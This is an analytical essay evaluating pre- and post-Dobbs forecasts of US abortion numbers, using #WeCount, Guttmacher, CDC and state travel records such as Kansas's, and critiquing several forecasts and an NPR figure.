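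Joyce started from the early 1970s, when New York and a few other states legalized abortion and birth rates fell by 5–10%. He gave several reasons why a reversal in 2022 would have a smaller effect. Abortion would stay legal in more states than in 1970, so trips would be shorter. People could find a clinic on the internet instead of relying on clandestine networks. Abortion funds would help patients on low incomes, and illegal abortion with pills was much safer and easier to get than illegal abortion had been before *Roe*. He gave no formula for getting from 5–10% to his forecast of 1–2%, and another economist could have accepted all of these points and arrived at 4%. But his forecast did account for workarounds, since pills and abortion funds were among his reasons for the lower figure.

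Joyce expected "tremendous hardship for many women" that would not appear in population statistics, and he did not think a small rise in births would mean that the bans did little harm.

Myers gave Meinhofer an updated version of her own projection. If 25 states banned abortion, 54% of women aged 15 to 44 would live farther from a clinic, and their average distance would rise from 35 miles to 282. About 24% of the women seeking an abortion in those places would be "trapped by distance and poverty." Births would rise by 3.4% in the counties where the drive got longer and by 1.8% nationally. She said that travel funds and pills ordered illegally by mail could soften the effect, but that it "remains to be seen" how many trapped women they would reach. Myers named the same workarounds as Joyce did in the same article but, unlike Joyce, left them out of her projection.

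Joyce's and Myers's forecasts can't be directly compared for accuracy. Myers's 3.4% assumes 25 bans, but only thirteen were in force, so many people had a shorter drive than in her scenario. Her figure also applies to counties where distance increased, whereas Joyce forecast births across whole states. Still, Joyce offered his figure as a ceiling, and the average rise of about 2% was at the top of his range.

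The other interviewees were mostly less specific. Mayra Pineda-Torres of the Georgia Institute of Technology expected the bans to have larger effects on abortions and births than the clinic closures in Texas and Wisconsin. She argued that some women could comply with the earlier restrictions, for example by making two visits to a clinic, while a ban left no way to comply. She was right that a ban leaves women no legal option in their own state, but her argument doesn't cover the options elsewhere, which expanded after the ruling.

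### The lawyers who expected a fight over pills

Legal scholars came closest to foreseeing shield laws, and some of them helped write the first one. David Cohen, Greer Donley and Rachel Rebouché had finished a draft of *The New Abortion Battleground* before the ruling, and the *Columbia Law Review* had already accepted it. They argued that overturning *Roe* would not end the courts' involvement in abortion, because states would start fighting with each other and with the federal government.

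Donley explained the argument on the same *Strict Scrutiny* episode in May 2022. A state with a ban might try to punish an out-of-state clinician who had treated one of its residents, perhaps by calling the trip a conspiracy to kill a fetus that its law defined as a person. She thought the Constitution should prevent this, but there was little case law, and hostile judges could exploit the gaps. A state that supported abortion rights could protect its clinicians without waiting for the courts. The three authors had worked with Connecticut legislators on a law under which the state would refuse to extradite clinicians or cooperate with outside investigations. The law also had a clawback provision to counter lawsuits brought under another state's abortion law. According to Donley, lawmakers in New York, New Jersey, California, Illinois and the District of Columbia had already introduced similar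 bills.

She also expected people in ban states to buy pills online, and described a possible legal defense of the drug. Nineteen states banned telehealth prescriptions of mifepristone, although the FDA had found them safe. A court might hold that the FDA's decision overrode those state laws, or even that a state could not ban an approved drug. This defense depended on winning in federal court, whereas a shield law required only that the clinician's home state refuse to cooperate.

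Rebouché wrote in The Atlantic in April 2022 that mailed pills would be "hard to trace and difficult to deter," even in states that prohibited telehealth abortion. The conservative site Hot Air excerpted the article, *There's no knowing what will happen when Roe falls*.

These arguments covered most of what later happened, except legal protection for clinicians who mail pills to patients in restrictive states. Fran Smith (2025) reports in her column *The Health Divide* that Cohen has since described the original idea as protecting clinicians who treated patients traveling from those states. A clinician who stays in Connecticut and treats a visiting Texan has a much stronger legal position than one who mails pills to Texas. In July 2022, after the ruling, Massachusetts extended protection to clinicians who mail pills.

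The scholars did not use their legal analysis to forecast the number of abortions, and it isn't clear that they could have. Cohen had helped design the workaround but did not foresee how much difference it would make. When the national number rose, he told Smith, "I was very surprised," and added that in retrospect he shouldn't have been.

### People who expected *Dobbs* to change less

By 2022 writers commonly mentioned pills. As early as January 2019, an article in The American Prospect suggested that medication abortion and telemedicine could produce "an entirely different future" from the one in dark forecasts of life without *Roe*. In December 2021, *What an America without Roe would look like* described pills as a "difficult-to-police home alternative to clinics" and predicted a fall in legal abortions. Far fewer writers concluded that the national number of abortions might not fall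 at all.

A May 2022 article in Patheos, addressed to abortion opponents, argued that overturning *Roe* would save far fewer "unborn lives" than many of them imagined. It first noted that three of the thirteen states with trigger bans, Texas, Oklahoma and Idaho, had already outlawed most abortions. The other ten accounted for 40,510 abortions in 2017, or 4.7% of the national total. Annual abortions had fallen by an average of almost 33,000 a year between 2011 and 2017, so even if all 40,510 disappeared, the drop would be only a little larger than an average year's decline.

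The article said many of them would not disappear. Women in Missouri would cross the river to Illinois, where they would no longer face Missouri's 72-hour waiting period. Patients anywhere could order pills from an overseas doctor, and states might find this almost impossible to stop. Clinics in places like California and New York were expanding, and the extra services "might be enough to offset" the reductions in conservative states.

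Of the forecasts covered here that were made before the ruling, none came closer to the national outcome than this one, but some of its reasoning was flawed. The trigger laws also banned pills, though the author wrote that they applied only to surgical abortion. The author also left out Texas, a serious omission because clinics there had still provided 2,164 abortions in the first month of the six-week ban. That is about 26,000 a year, which adds nearly two thirds to the total for the ten states. The central prediction is also hard to score because it uses the word "might". But the author had recognized that restrictive states account for a small share of American abortions, and that sympathizers elsewhere would respond to the bans by making abortion easier to get.

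Some abortion opponents also say they never expected *Dobbs* to settle the matter. Jay Watts (2022), who writes against abortion, called an essay *The End of Roe and the Beginning of a New Fight*. Randall O'Bannon of the National Right to Life organization told NBC News, "We were under no illusions that Dobbs was going to solve the problem." But O'Bannon said this more than two years after the ruling, when the national abortion count had already risen, so it can't count as a forecast. Expecting a long political struggle is also different from expecting the number of abortions to hold steady, since an activist could have predicted a large fall in the ban states followed by years of campaigning in the others.

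Crowd forecasts would have been a useful check on all these individuals' predictions. Metaculus, which pools its users' probability estimates, Good Judgment, which recruits forecasters with strong records, and prediction markets all publish odds on public events. There is no known question from any of them on the number of abortions after *Dobbs*.

### Bruenig's two percent

Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, often gets credit for foreseeing that *Dobbs* would barely reduce abortion. He wrote three short pieces on the subject before October 2023, all after the first #WeCount data came out, so his estimates are early readings of data rather than forecasts.

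The first appeared in the magazine Jacobin in November 2022, and the site Portside republished it as *Even After Dobbs, Abortions Still Haven't Plummeted*. Between April and August, monthly abortions had fallen by 12,500 in states with bans or significant restrictions and risen by 7,140 elsewhere. The net loss of 5,360 was about 6% of the earlier total. Bruenig treated the net loss as an upper limit because the data did not include pills obtained informally.

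A month later, in *Abortion Pills After Dobbs*, he tried to count them. Monthly requests to Aid Access had risen by 2,400, with about two thirds of the increase (1,600) coming from states with bans. Las Libres, a Mexican volunteer network, expected to help end about 20,000 pregnancies in the United States that year, or 1,667 a month. Together these equaled about 60% of the missing 5,360 abortions, so he cut his estimate of the fall from 6% to about 2.5%. In June 2023, in *Abortion Down By Less Than 3 Percent*, he compared April 2022 with the average month from July 2022 to March 2023 and found a fall of 3.5% (his own figures give 3.3%). Allowing for informal pills, he put the true fall at "around 1 or 2 percent."

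The allowance for pills is the weak part of the calculation. Bruenig counted every Las Libres abortion as an extra one caused by the bans, although he acknowledged that he couldn't tell how many were. He also treated each additional request to Aid Access as an abortion. Foster warned against adding pills in this way in her 2023 slides, noting that many people had received informal pills before *Dobbs* and that others might be ordering them for future use. Bruenig also didn't estimate how many abortions would have occurred without the bans, so if abortions were already increasing, he understated the bans' effect.

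His one real forecast, in the first piece, was that the fall in abortions would shrink as more people learned about travel and pills. By June 2023 the latest monthly totals were back at their earlier level, and in October he reported in *Abortions Now Exceed Pre-Dobbs Levels* that they had passed it. He got the direction right when the published count still showed thousands fewer abortions a month.

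His 2% is also closer to Foster's figure of a quarter than it appears. According to the #WeCount data in his first piece, only about 10% of US abortions before the ruling took place in the states that later banned abortion. If the whole 2% national fall came from those states, it would equal about a fifth of the abortions that used to take place there. If it also came from the states with significant restrictions, which had another 16% of the national total, it would equal about 8% of the abortions in the two groups combined.

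## Counts from abortion providers

Bruenig had to keep lowering his estimate partly because the data kept changing. No law requires clinics to report abortions to the federal government, so every national total comes from asking providers for their numbers and estimating the rest. The two organizations that do this, the Society of Family Planning and the Guttmacher Institute, agree that US clinicians provided about 1.126 million abortions in 2025, a fifth more than in 2020. Their counts alone don't show how much the bans reduced that number.

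The federal government's abortion count is too incomplete to show how accurate the forecasts were. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gets its figures from state health agencies that choose to report them. Four states that don't report (California, Maryland, New Hampshire and New Jersey) had about a quarter of all US abortions in 2020, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). The newest CDC figures are for 2022, and KFF notes that the agency has published none since the second Trump administration began.

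### How #WeCount fills its gaps

In early 2022 the Society of Family Planning listed every clinic, doctor's office, hospital and virtual clinic it could find that provided abortions. It pays participating providers for each monthly count. By October 2023, 83% of known providers had agreed to take part, according to the society's *#WeCount Report April 2022 to June 2023* (2023). Their counts made up 82% of the abortions in the total, and the society estimated the rest.

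If a clinic skips a month, the society estimates its count by assuming that it changed in line with those of other providers in the state. A clinic that reported 200 abortions in March but did not report in April gets 190 for April if the others fell by 5%. For clinics that never report, the researchers use news articles, state records, people who know the clinic and the median for similar facilities. A virtual clinic that never reports gets the median of the other virtual clinics in that state. This last rule could badly undercount abortions if a very large supplier of mailed pills never reported.

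Estimates make up 22% of the 2025 abortion total in the Society of Family Planning's *#WeCount Report April 2022 through December 2025* (2026), compared with 11% for April 2022 to December 2024. About 248,000 abortions in the 2025 total are estimated, while the national total rose by only about 18,000 from 2024. An overestimate of about 7% in the estimated part would account for the whole increase.

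#WeCount also misses some abortions entirely. It leaves out self-managed abortions by design, and individual hospitals and private doctors may underreport. In the other direction, it counts pills that clinicians mailed, whether or not anyone took them. That hardly mattered in April 2022, when telehealth accounted for about 5% of the total, but in 2025 the share was 28%. If one package in ten went unused (an invented figure), the 2025 total would be about 32,000 too high.

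### Guttmacher's census and its monthly samples

Until *Dobbs*, Guttmacher periodically tried to contact every known abortion provider in the country. It has conducted this census 19 times since 1973. The most recent was for 2020, when it had to estimate only 12% of abortions. The census was thorough but slow, while states were changing their laws within weeks of *Dobbs*. Since January 2023, Guttmacher has instead asked a sample of providers for their numbers each month. A statistical model combines their answers with every provider's past caseload to produce a range for each state and month. Published figures can change because estimates for past months become more precise as new answers arrive, according to the Guttmacher Institute's *Monthly Abortion Provision Study*. Pew Research Center warns that the monthly estimates are not directly comparable with the old census, though Guttmacher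 does compare them.

The Guttmacher Institute asks providers to exclude pills supplied to people who aren't pregnant but want them in reserve. Its count also leaves out abortions under the exceptions to total bans and abortions not provided by a US clinician. Until March 2026, the count left out states with total bans. The institute then added abortions using pills that clinicians mail to residents of those states, about 74,000 in 2024.

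The two counts are not fully independent. Guttmacher's model uses historical caseloads, and #WeCount used Guttmacher's 2020 census to estimate caseloads at clinics that did not report to it. If that census was wrong about a group of clinics that no longer answers surveys, both totals could contain the same error. Their agreement is still reassuring, since most of each total comes from providers' current reports.

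### From 930,160 to 1.126 million

In the table, the #WeCount totals for 2023 and 2024 are twelve times the monthly average in the June 2026 release, which revised earlier years. The Guttmacher total for 2023 comes from figures in *How Many Abortions Are Occurring in America Post-Dobbs?* (2025), a paper by the Charlotte Lozier Institute, the research arm of an anti-abortion group.

| Year | Guttmacher, total | #WeCount, monthly average | #WeCount, total |
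|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 930,160 | | |
| 2022 | | 77,560 (April to December) | |
| 2023 | 1,029,000 (without ban states) | 85,780 | 1,029,000 |
| 2024 | 1,124,000 | 92,400 | 1,109,000 |
| 2025 | 1,126,000 | 93,900 | 1,126,760 |

The 2025 total is the highest since 2009, according to the Guttmacher Institute, but well below the peak of slightly over 1.6 million in 1990. Growth has slowed a lot. Guttmacher's estimate barely changed between 2024 and 2025, and the #WeCount average rose by 1.6%. The number may still be rising slowly. Angelus News quotes Guttmacher figures of 296,130 abortions in the first three months of 2026, up from 292,590 in the same months of 2025.

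Some of the increases in the table are larger than the real changes. The 2022 average omits January to March, and abortions are usually more frequent in the first half of the year, so the rise from 2022 to 2023 is exaggerated. The rise in Guttmacher's total from 2023 to 2024 is mostly due to a change in coverage. Its count for states without total bans rose only 2%, from about 1,029,000 to 1,049,000. Nearly all the rest of the rise comes from pills mailed to states with total bans, which the 2023 figure leaves out. #WeCount began counting pills mailed under shield laws in July 2023, so its 2023 average includes only half a year of them.

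Older #WeCount figures also remain in use. KFF gives 1.05 million abortions for 2023 alongside a monthly average of 85,780, which comes to 1.03 million. The larger number probably comes from an earlier release.

### A reported fall that became a small rise

For most of the first year after *Dobbs*, the published counts supported the forecasters who had expected a national fall in abortions. The Society of Family Planning's *New Report Shows Major Drop in Abortion Access Across the Country* (2023), a press release from April of that year, reported 32,260 fewer abortions between July and December 2022. In June, the society extended the count to March 2023, and the cumulative decline shrank to 25,640. In October, with data through June, it reported a cumulative increase of 2,200. The monthly average was 82,298 in the year after the ruling, compared with 82,115 in April and May 2022.

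New months of data explain much of the reversal. Without any revisions, turning a loss of 25,640 into a gain of 2,200 would have required April, May and June 2023 to average 9,280 abortions a month above the baseline. That is high but possible, because March was 10,565 above it. But the society also changed its baseline from April 2022 to the average of April and May 2022, added newly recruited clinics and refined its estimates for missing ones. The published totals don't show how much the new months and each of these changes contributed to the swing.

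The June press release, the Society of Family Planning's *New #WeCount Report Shows More Than 25,000 Fewer Abortions* (2023), also misdescribed its number when it stated that more than 25,000 people "were unable to get an abortion from a provider." The 25,640 was a net change, the losses in some states minus the gains in others. If one person in Texas could not get an abortion, but easier access in California let one more person there get one, the net change would be zero.

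A gain of 2,200 in almost a million is too small to distinguish from no change, given that 18% of the count was estimated. The changes within groups of states were far larger. Fourteen states had total bans for at least part of the year, and clinicians there provided 94,930 fewer abortions than they would have at the April and May rate. In states with six-week bans, the drop was 19,660. The Society of Family Planning's *#WeCount Report Shows Major Disruption in Abortion Care One Year After Dobbs* (2023) attributes the 19,660 to three states, but the full report gives the same figure for Georgia alone. Ohio and South Carolina had six-week bans for only the first two months. Altogether, abortions fell by 114,590 in the total-ban and six-week states and rose by 116,790 in the rest of the country.

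Five states account for about three fifths of the gain in the Society of Family Planning's count. Illinois and Florida each had more than 20,000 extra abortions, North Carolina nearly 12,000, and California and New Mexico a little under 9,000 each. Many states in the Northeast and Northwest had no surge. This pattern suggests travel, but California is far from most of the ban states, and a count by place can't separate visitors from residents. The decrease of 115,000 abortions in some states and the matching increase in others therefore shouldn't be assumed to involve the same people.

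Texas already had its six-week ban during the baseline months, so its recorded loss was only 36,970. Measured against the same months of 2021, the loss would have been 62,200. Using the larger number would turn the national gain of 2,200 into a loss of about 23,000. But this correction is too large, because many Texans were already getting abortions in other states that spring, and #WeCount's baseline counts them in those states. The true national change is probably between these two figures.

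### Why 115,000 does not confirm the 2019 forecast

Myers, Jones and Upadhyay predicted in 2019 that between 93,546 and 143,561 women would be unable to reach a clinic in the first year. The recorded loss of 114,590 is close to the middle of that range but measures something different, so the match does not show that the forecast was accurate.

The forecast estimated how many abortions would no longer happen at any clinic, so it would not count a woman from Tennessee who drove to Illinois for hers. The #WeCount figure is the fall in abortions provided *inside* the restricting states, so her abortion counts toward that loss and toward the gain elsewhere. In the invented country with states A and B, the first quantity is the 30 fewer abortions A's residents obtain, and the second is the 90 fewer provided in A because its clinics close.

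The forecasters expected about a third of the abortions in the affected regions to be lost and the rest to take place at more distant clinics. At that rate, only about 38,000 of the 114,590 would have been lost. The forecast number was larger because it assumed bans in 21 states, including several big ones where abortions continued, so its resemblance to the recorded loss is a coincidence.

### The rise that began in 2017

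The annual number of abortions in the United States had been falling for decades before it turned upward in 2017. By 2020 it had grown by 67,840, or 8%, according to Guttmacher figures that Live Action cites. The rise seems to have continued. The monthly average in April and May 2022 was 6% above the 2020 average, even with a six-week ban in Texas, though abortions are normally more common in spring. KFF suggests that wider Medicaid coverage in some states and more money from abortion funds may explain the increase.

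The first-year gain of 2,200 abortions depends on #WeCount's baseline, which treats the monthly number as if it would have stayed at its spring 2022 level without *Dobbs*. If the number had instead kept growing at the 2017–2020 rate of about 2.6% a year, the first year after the ruling would have had roughly 15,000 more abortions than it did, and the gain becomes a modest shortfall. Adjusting for the seasonal pattern would increase the gain, because a baseline of two spring months is high for a whole year. Either adjustment is larger than the gain itself.

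If the earlier trend of 2.6% growth a year had continued from 2020, there would have been about 1,055,000 abortions in 2025. The actual total was some 71,000 higher. By this calculation, the earlier trend accounts for nearly two thirds of the rise since 2020. *New Guttmacher Data Shows Slight Abortion Increase in 2025* (2026), a column for abortion opponents, similarly concludes that the increase that began in 2017 "has continued through the Dobbs decision."

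A line through 2017 and 2020 is a weak guide to 2025 because it doesn't reflect the FDA's decision to allow pills by mail. The median price at virtual clinics fell from $239 in 2021 to $150 in 2023, according to KFF, while in-person clinics charged about $600. Without the bans, cheap mailed pills could have raised the total well above the projected 1,055,000, and perhaps above the actual 1,126,760. But some of the new funding and services were a response to *Dobbs* and might not have existed without it. This series therefore can't show the national effect of the bans, and even whether they raised or lowered the 2025 total depends on assumptions about telehealth.

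### The Charlotte Lozier Institute's reading

The Charlotte Lozier Institute, which opposes abortion, calls the two counts the best data researchers have, even though supporters of abortion rights produce them. Its main complaint is that abortion providers share their numbers only with organizations that support them, and that neither organization publishes totals for individual clinics. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the results. This criticism is fair, and Guttmacher only partly addresses it by publishing the code for its model.

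The institute concludes that state bans prevent some abortions, but not enough to offset the growth in travel, mailed pills and abortions among residents of states where abortion is legal. It emphasizes the growth in abortions among these residents. Between 2020 and 2023, abortions rose in 34 of the 38 places where abortion stayed legal for at least part of 2023, and in 25 of those 34, residents accounted for more of the increase than visitors did. The nine exceptions include Illinois, Florida, North Carolina and New Mexico, four of the five states with the largest gains in the first year. The comparison with 2020 also includes two years of growth unrelated to the ruling.

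The paper argues, sensibly, that providers would have adopted some of their new methods without *Dobbs*. An abortion by mail in 2024 therefore can't automatically be counted as a replacement for one that a closed clinic would have provided, since both might have happened without the ruling. Without knowing what individual women did, the paper says, it is impossible to calculate how many abortions were prevented and how many were replaced.

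The institute is less careful about the states with bans. Using #WeCount data, it compares half a year of 2020 with half a year of 2023 in 13 states that had total or six-week bans throughout 2023. Abortions among residents, whether in their own state or elsewhere, rose in ten of these states, with a net increase of 6,245 across all 13. The institute calls this a "definitive increase," but more recorded abortions do not necessarily mean that more residents ended a pregnancy. The 2023 figure includes mailed pills that some people never took. The 2020 figure leaves out pills from overseas, and some people who used that source later switched to US clinicians.

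Steupert (2026) updated the institute's analysis in *Abortions Killed 1,129,000 Babies in America in 2025* and again accepted that the national total had risen. Her figure for 2025 differs from #WeCount's by only about 2,000.

### Did abortions nearly double?

In June 2026, *Despite state bans, abortions have almost doubled* (Wells, 2026), a story for NPR and KFF Health News, reported a much larger increase, with "nearly twice as many abortions in the U.S. in 2025" as in 2021. It attributed the numbers to #WeCount. The host who interviewed Wells on air made the same comparison with the period before the ruling. NPR later added the date of *Dobbs* to the sentence in the online story but kept the claim.

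#WeCount has no figure for 2021, because its data start in April 2022. For 1,126,760 to be nearly double, there would have to have been fewer than 600,000 or so abortions in 2021. Guttmacher counted 930,160 in 2020, and CDC's *Abortion Surveillance* shows an increase from 2020 to 2021 in the places that reported every year. A fall of more than a third in 2021, followed by a recovery to about 82,000 a month by the next spring, is not credible.

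The most likely explanation is that NPR's story compared a nearly complete count for 2025 with the CDC's incomplete count for 2021. According to Live Action, the CDC recorded 620,327 abortions in 2020 and less than 1% more in 2021, without data from California and three other states. The 2025 total is about 1.8 times the CDC's 2021 number, which a reporter might well round to "nearly twice." NPR has not explained the figure, so this is a guess. If the actual number in 2021 was between 930,000 and 960,000, as Guttmacher's 2020 count and the earlier growth suggest, abortions rose by about a fifth from 2021 to 2025.

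## Records of travel between states

Records of where patients live distinguish visitors from residents, which provider counts can't do. Comparing the first half of 2023 with half of 2020, the Guttmacher Institute attributed 87% of the increase in abortions in New Mexico, 71% in Illinois and 65% in Florida to patients from other states. The share was 16% in California and 7% in New York, which together provided almost 29,000 more abortions, nearly nine tenths of them to their own residents. A good part of the national rise therefore did not come from people leaving ban states.

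### Working out where a patient lives

Many state health agencies record the home state of each abortion patient. For the 2020 baseline, Guttmacher's researchers used these records to reassign the abortions provided in each state to the patients' home states. Where an agency did not collect this information or could not provide it, the researchers got it from clinics, as Maddow-Zimet and Kost explain in *Even Before Roe Was Overturned*. Guttmacher's estimates since 2023 come from its monthly sample of providers.

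Between 2017 and 2020, before *Dobbs*, abortions provided in Missouri fell from 4.0 to 0.1 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, while abortions obtained by Missouri residents rose from 8.4 to 9.9. By 2020, 99% of Missourians who had an abortion left the state for it. Travel more than made up for the decline within Missouri, but leaving the state was relatively easy because its two largest cities lie on the borders of Illinois and Kansas.

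Records of patients' home states probably miss some travelers, because patients who fear prosecution have a reason to give a friend's address. *Telehealth Overtakes Travel in States With Total Abortion Bans* (Grossi, 2026) mentions undisclosed residence as a possible source of undercounting.

### The rise to 2023 and the decline since

| Year | Everyone who crossed a state line | Residents of states with total bans |
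|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 81,120 | 19,000 to 25,000 (yearly range, 2013–2020) |
| 2021 | no national estimate | |
| 2022 | no national estimate | |
| 2023 | about 170,000 | 89,620 |
| 2024 | 154,000 | 74,000 |
| 2025 | 142,000 | 62,000 |

NBC News reported an earlier, slightly higher estimate of more than 171,000 travelers for 2023. By either estimate, the number had roughly doubled since 2020. The share of abortion patients who traveled had already grown before *Dobbs*, from 6% in 2011 to 9% in 2020, as states added restrictions.

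No one has produced a national total of abortion travel between states for 2021, when Texas's six-week ban took effect, or 2022, when *Dobbs* did. KFF's *Percentage of Legal Abortions Obtained by Out-of-State Residents* lists 2022 shares for individual states, but California and Maryland did not report theirs.

The figures in the right-hand column come from more than one analysis. The 2023 figure is from a research letter by Jones, Aiken and Maddow-Zimet, summarized by Grossi. The letter's figure for 2025 is 64,590, not 62,000. By the letter's figures, residents of states with bans made about 25,000 fewer trips in 2025 than in 2023, which accounts for most of the national decline of 28,000. Over the same period, clinicians in other states greatly increased the number of pills they mailed to residents of states with bans.

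Travel out of Florida for abortions rose after the state's six-week ban began in May 2024. About 2,800 Floridians left the state for an abortion in 2023, 8,200 in 2024 and 10,200 in 2025, according to a Guttmacher Institute report. (The institute's press release on the same data gives 8,200 for 2025, apparently by mistake.) Florida had also been taking patients from Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and Mississippi, and travel from all four states fell steeply because of the ban.

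### Kansas, year by year

Kansas is a good state to follow because its law requires physicians and hospitals to report abortions (Kansas Department of Health and Environment, *Abortions in Kansas, 2022*, 2023). *Abortion bans, restrictions in nearby states continues driving demand in Kansas* (Carpenter, 2026) gives the department's totals and the number of Kansans among the patients. The difference is the number of patients from other states.

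| Year | All abortions in Kansas | Kansas residents | Visitors | Visitors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7,849 | 3,937 | 3,912 | 50% |
| 2022 | 12,319 | 3,844 | 8,475 | 69% |
| 2023 | 19,467 | 4,356 | 15,111 | 78% |
| 2024 | 19,811 | 4,763 | 15,048 | 76% |

The number of out-of-state abortion patients in Kansas almost quadrupled in two years and then leveled off. In 2023, Texans outnumbered Kansans among the patients, according to KCUR's *Kansas provided more abortions in 2023 than ever before* (2024). Visitors evidently did not displace local patients for long. Abortions among Kansas residents fell about 2% in 2022, when demand from other states first surged, but by 2024 they were 21% above their 2021 level.

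Kansas's records and the Guttmacher Institute's estimates disagree on whether travel to the state for abortions rose in 2024. KCUR's *Out-of-state patients drove Kansas abortion numbers up in 2024, study finds* (2025) reported Guttmacher's estimate of 22,720 abortions, up 18% in a year, mostly because of travelers. The state counted 19,811, up 2%, with slightly fewer visitors than the year before. Guttmacher put visitors at 71% of its total, or about 16,100, only about 1,100 more than the state did. Most of the gap between the totals is therefore among Kansans, and some of it may be pills that clinicians elsewhere mailed to them without reporting to Kansas. The state's count is the better guide to travel in 2024, because reporting is compulsory and Guttmacher extrapolates from a sample. Guttmacher estimates that visitors fell from 16,000 in 2024 to 14,000 in 2025.

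Illinois receives more travelers than any other state. Its out-of-state patients more than tripled, from roughly 5,600 in half of 2020 to 18,870 in the first half of 2023. NBC News reported the increase as 71%, which was probably travel's share of the state's overall increase in abortions. The full-year figures were 35,470 in 2024, according to the Guttmacher Institute, and 32,000 in 2025.

### Clinics, hours and donated money

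Kansas clinics needed more staff and rooms than they had in 2021 to handle two and a half times as many patients. They opened new branches and hired more people, according to Kansas Public Radio (2025). Planned Parenthood opened a clinic in 2024 in Pittsburg, near the Missouri and Oklahoma borders. Elsewhere, some clinics in ban states moved to the nearest state where abortion remained legal, and others stayed open longer each day. David Cohen, a law professor who worked on the first shield laws, and the sociologist Carole Joffe describe these changes in Ms. Magazine's *Abortion Access Can't Depend on Rage Donations*. Donations paid for some of the expansion.

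The 88% rise in donations allowed abortion funds to distribute $37 million to more than 102,000 people, about a tenth of all abortion patients, according to Myers and colleagues. That averages about $360 each, well short of the $600 that a medication abortion typically cost at a clinic in 2023, before travel. Many recipients needed help with a local appointment rather than a trip. Even so, the National Network of Abortion Funds estimated that its payments tripled in the year after *Dobbs*, faster growth than one would have expected from Foster's doubts in May 2022.

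Sustaining donations to abortion funds was harder. By November 2024, fund leaders were telling NBC News that donations had fallen significantly over the previous year, and a Florida fund was limiting how much it gave each person. In 2025, funds in Texas and New York reported lower donations, according to the Guttmacher Institute's *States Without Total Abortion Bans See Declines in Clinician-Provided Abortions*. Cohen and Joffe cite the director of one Texas fund, who said that 500 people had asked for help and the fund could assist 87.

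The Guttmacher Institute reports that the network's member funds spent almost $15 million in 2025 on practical support, such as transport, lodging and child care, for just over 25,000 people. Even if all of them crossed a state line, they would be only about 18% of that year's travelers. The rest paid their own way or had help from relatives, clinics or other charities. So a cut in fund budgets would not reduce travel by the same proportion, though it would affect people who couldn't otherwise afford the trip. The funding shortage developed in the same period that clinicians began mailing pills to states with bans, so its timing doesn't show how much of the decline in travel it caused.

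### Did people travel more than the models implied?

The records show little evidence that people traveled more than distance models based on the 2010s assumed, despite the new funding and clinics.

Texas is the simplest test, because almost all patients there live more than 200 miles from a clinic. Texas clinics provided 4,313 abortions in September 2020, or about 52,000 a year at that pace. In 2023, nearly 34,000 Texans traveled for an abortion, about 65% of that number. On the curve Myers published in 2021, abortions fall to between 66% and 69% of their earlier level when the nearest clinic goes from next door to 200 or 300 miles away. The comparison is rougher than this close match suggests, because many Texans did not live next door to a clinic to begin with and a single month is a weak baseline. Still, the number of Texans who traveled did not exceed the earlier rate of abortions in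 the state.

Across all the ban states, travel fell somewhat short of what was forecast. Myers and colleagues cite a forecast from the later version of the same model that the bans' effect on distance would stop 21% of ban-state residents who wanted an abortion from getting one, leaving 79 resident abortions for every 100 without the bans. Guttmacher's data show 68 in 2023 for every 100 in 2020. The shortfall is larger if demand was growing. Resident abortions rose by 12% in states that were hostile to abortion but still allowed it, and if demand in the ban states grew as much, the 68 should be compared with 112, which gives 61%. The 2019 forecast from Texas data alone was closer on this measure, with a predicted fall of 32.8% against an actual 32%, though it assumed bans in 21 states.

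Guttmacher's 2023 figures for ban states left out mailed pills, which complicates the comparison because some of the people who received them would otherwise have traveled. About 12,400 Texans got pills from clinicians in other states that year. The Texas figure would stay at 65% if none of them would have traveled without the pills, but it would rise to 89% if all of them would have, and the model's forecast would then look far too pessimistic. The records can establish only that the number of people who actually traveled was close to the models' predictions or below them.

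The extra help did not push travel higher, perhaps because clinics filled up and because a ban can deter people in ways that a longer drive does not. Myers and colleagues infer such a deterrent effect from a small rise in births even where the distance to a clinic had not changed. In interviews for *Patient-Reported Experiences of Abortion Travel*, many people who had traveled said they had been afraid someone would report them. One, who had gone for ultrasounds in Arkansas, was scared even to type the word "abortion" into a search engine.

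### The journeys that Southerners were not expected to make

In a 2019 Guttmacher Institute press release, Rachel Jones said that even with new border clinics it was "unlikely that many residents in the South" would manage long trips across several states, but many later did. About 800 Louisianans went to Texas for an abortion in 2020. In 2023, after Texas had banned abortion, more than 3,500 crossed several states to reach places such as Florida, Illinois and Georgia, according to the Guttmacher Institute's *Latest Data Confirm People Are Traveling Farther Distances to Access Abortion Care*. New Mexico is the only state bordering Texas where abortion is legal, but only 42% of Texans who traveled for an abortion in 2025 went there. Another 23% went to Kansas, 3,380 people went to Colorado and 470 went to New York.

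Jones gave no number and was speaking of the long run. The number of Texans traveling fell from nearly 34,000 in 2023 to just over 28,000 in 2024 and almost 23,000 in 2025. But many more Texans were by then getting pills at home and had less need to travel, so the decline is not clear evidence for her view. Judging by 2023, her statement was wrong about Texas, where the number who traveled was about two thirds of the earlier number of abortions. It was also more pessimistic than the distance model in the study she had co-written, which predicted that most people in the affected regions would still reach a clinic.

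The routes also show that the drive to the nearest clinic is an incomplete measure. For Floridians more than six weeks pregnant, North Carolina is the closest state that allows abortion at that stage, and 2,310 of them went there in 2025. About 2,300 went to New York, which is more than 1,000 miles away for most of them. North Carolina requires a 72-hour wait after in-person counseling, which means two trips or several nights in a hotel. Beyond a certain distance, the price of a flight or having someone to stay with may matter more than mileage.

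### Waits, and the people who stayed home

There is much less evidence on delays than on travel. *Study finds telehealth abortion care increases abortion access*, from ANSIRH, a reproductive health research group at the University of California, San Francisco, reports longer waits at clinics receiving out-of-state patients but gives no figures. Emily Wales, who runs Planned Parenthood's clinics in Kansas and Missouri, told KMUW (2026) that providers were still overwhelmed at times and that "care can take longer to access." By then, more than three years had passed since the ruling and the clinics had expanded. Myers and colleagues measured how easily patients could get appointments in the cities they would travel to, and found that births rose more when those appointments were scarce.

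Clinic records don't include people who never reach a clinic. One indirect way to learn about them is to compare patients who traveled with patients who got pills at home. Fiastro and colleagues compared Texans who went to one Kansas clinic with Texans who used one telehealth service in the first half of 2024. Of the clinic patients, 39% lived at least 400 miles from the nearest abortion facility, compared with 66% of the telehealth patients. Among patients whose ethnicity was recorded, 3% of the clinic patients were Hispanic, compared with 32% of the telehealth patients.

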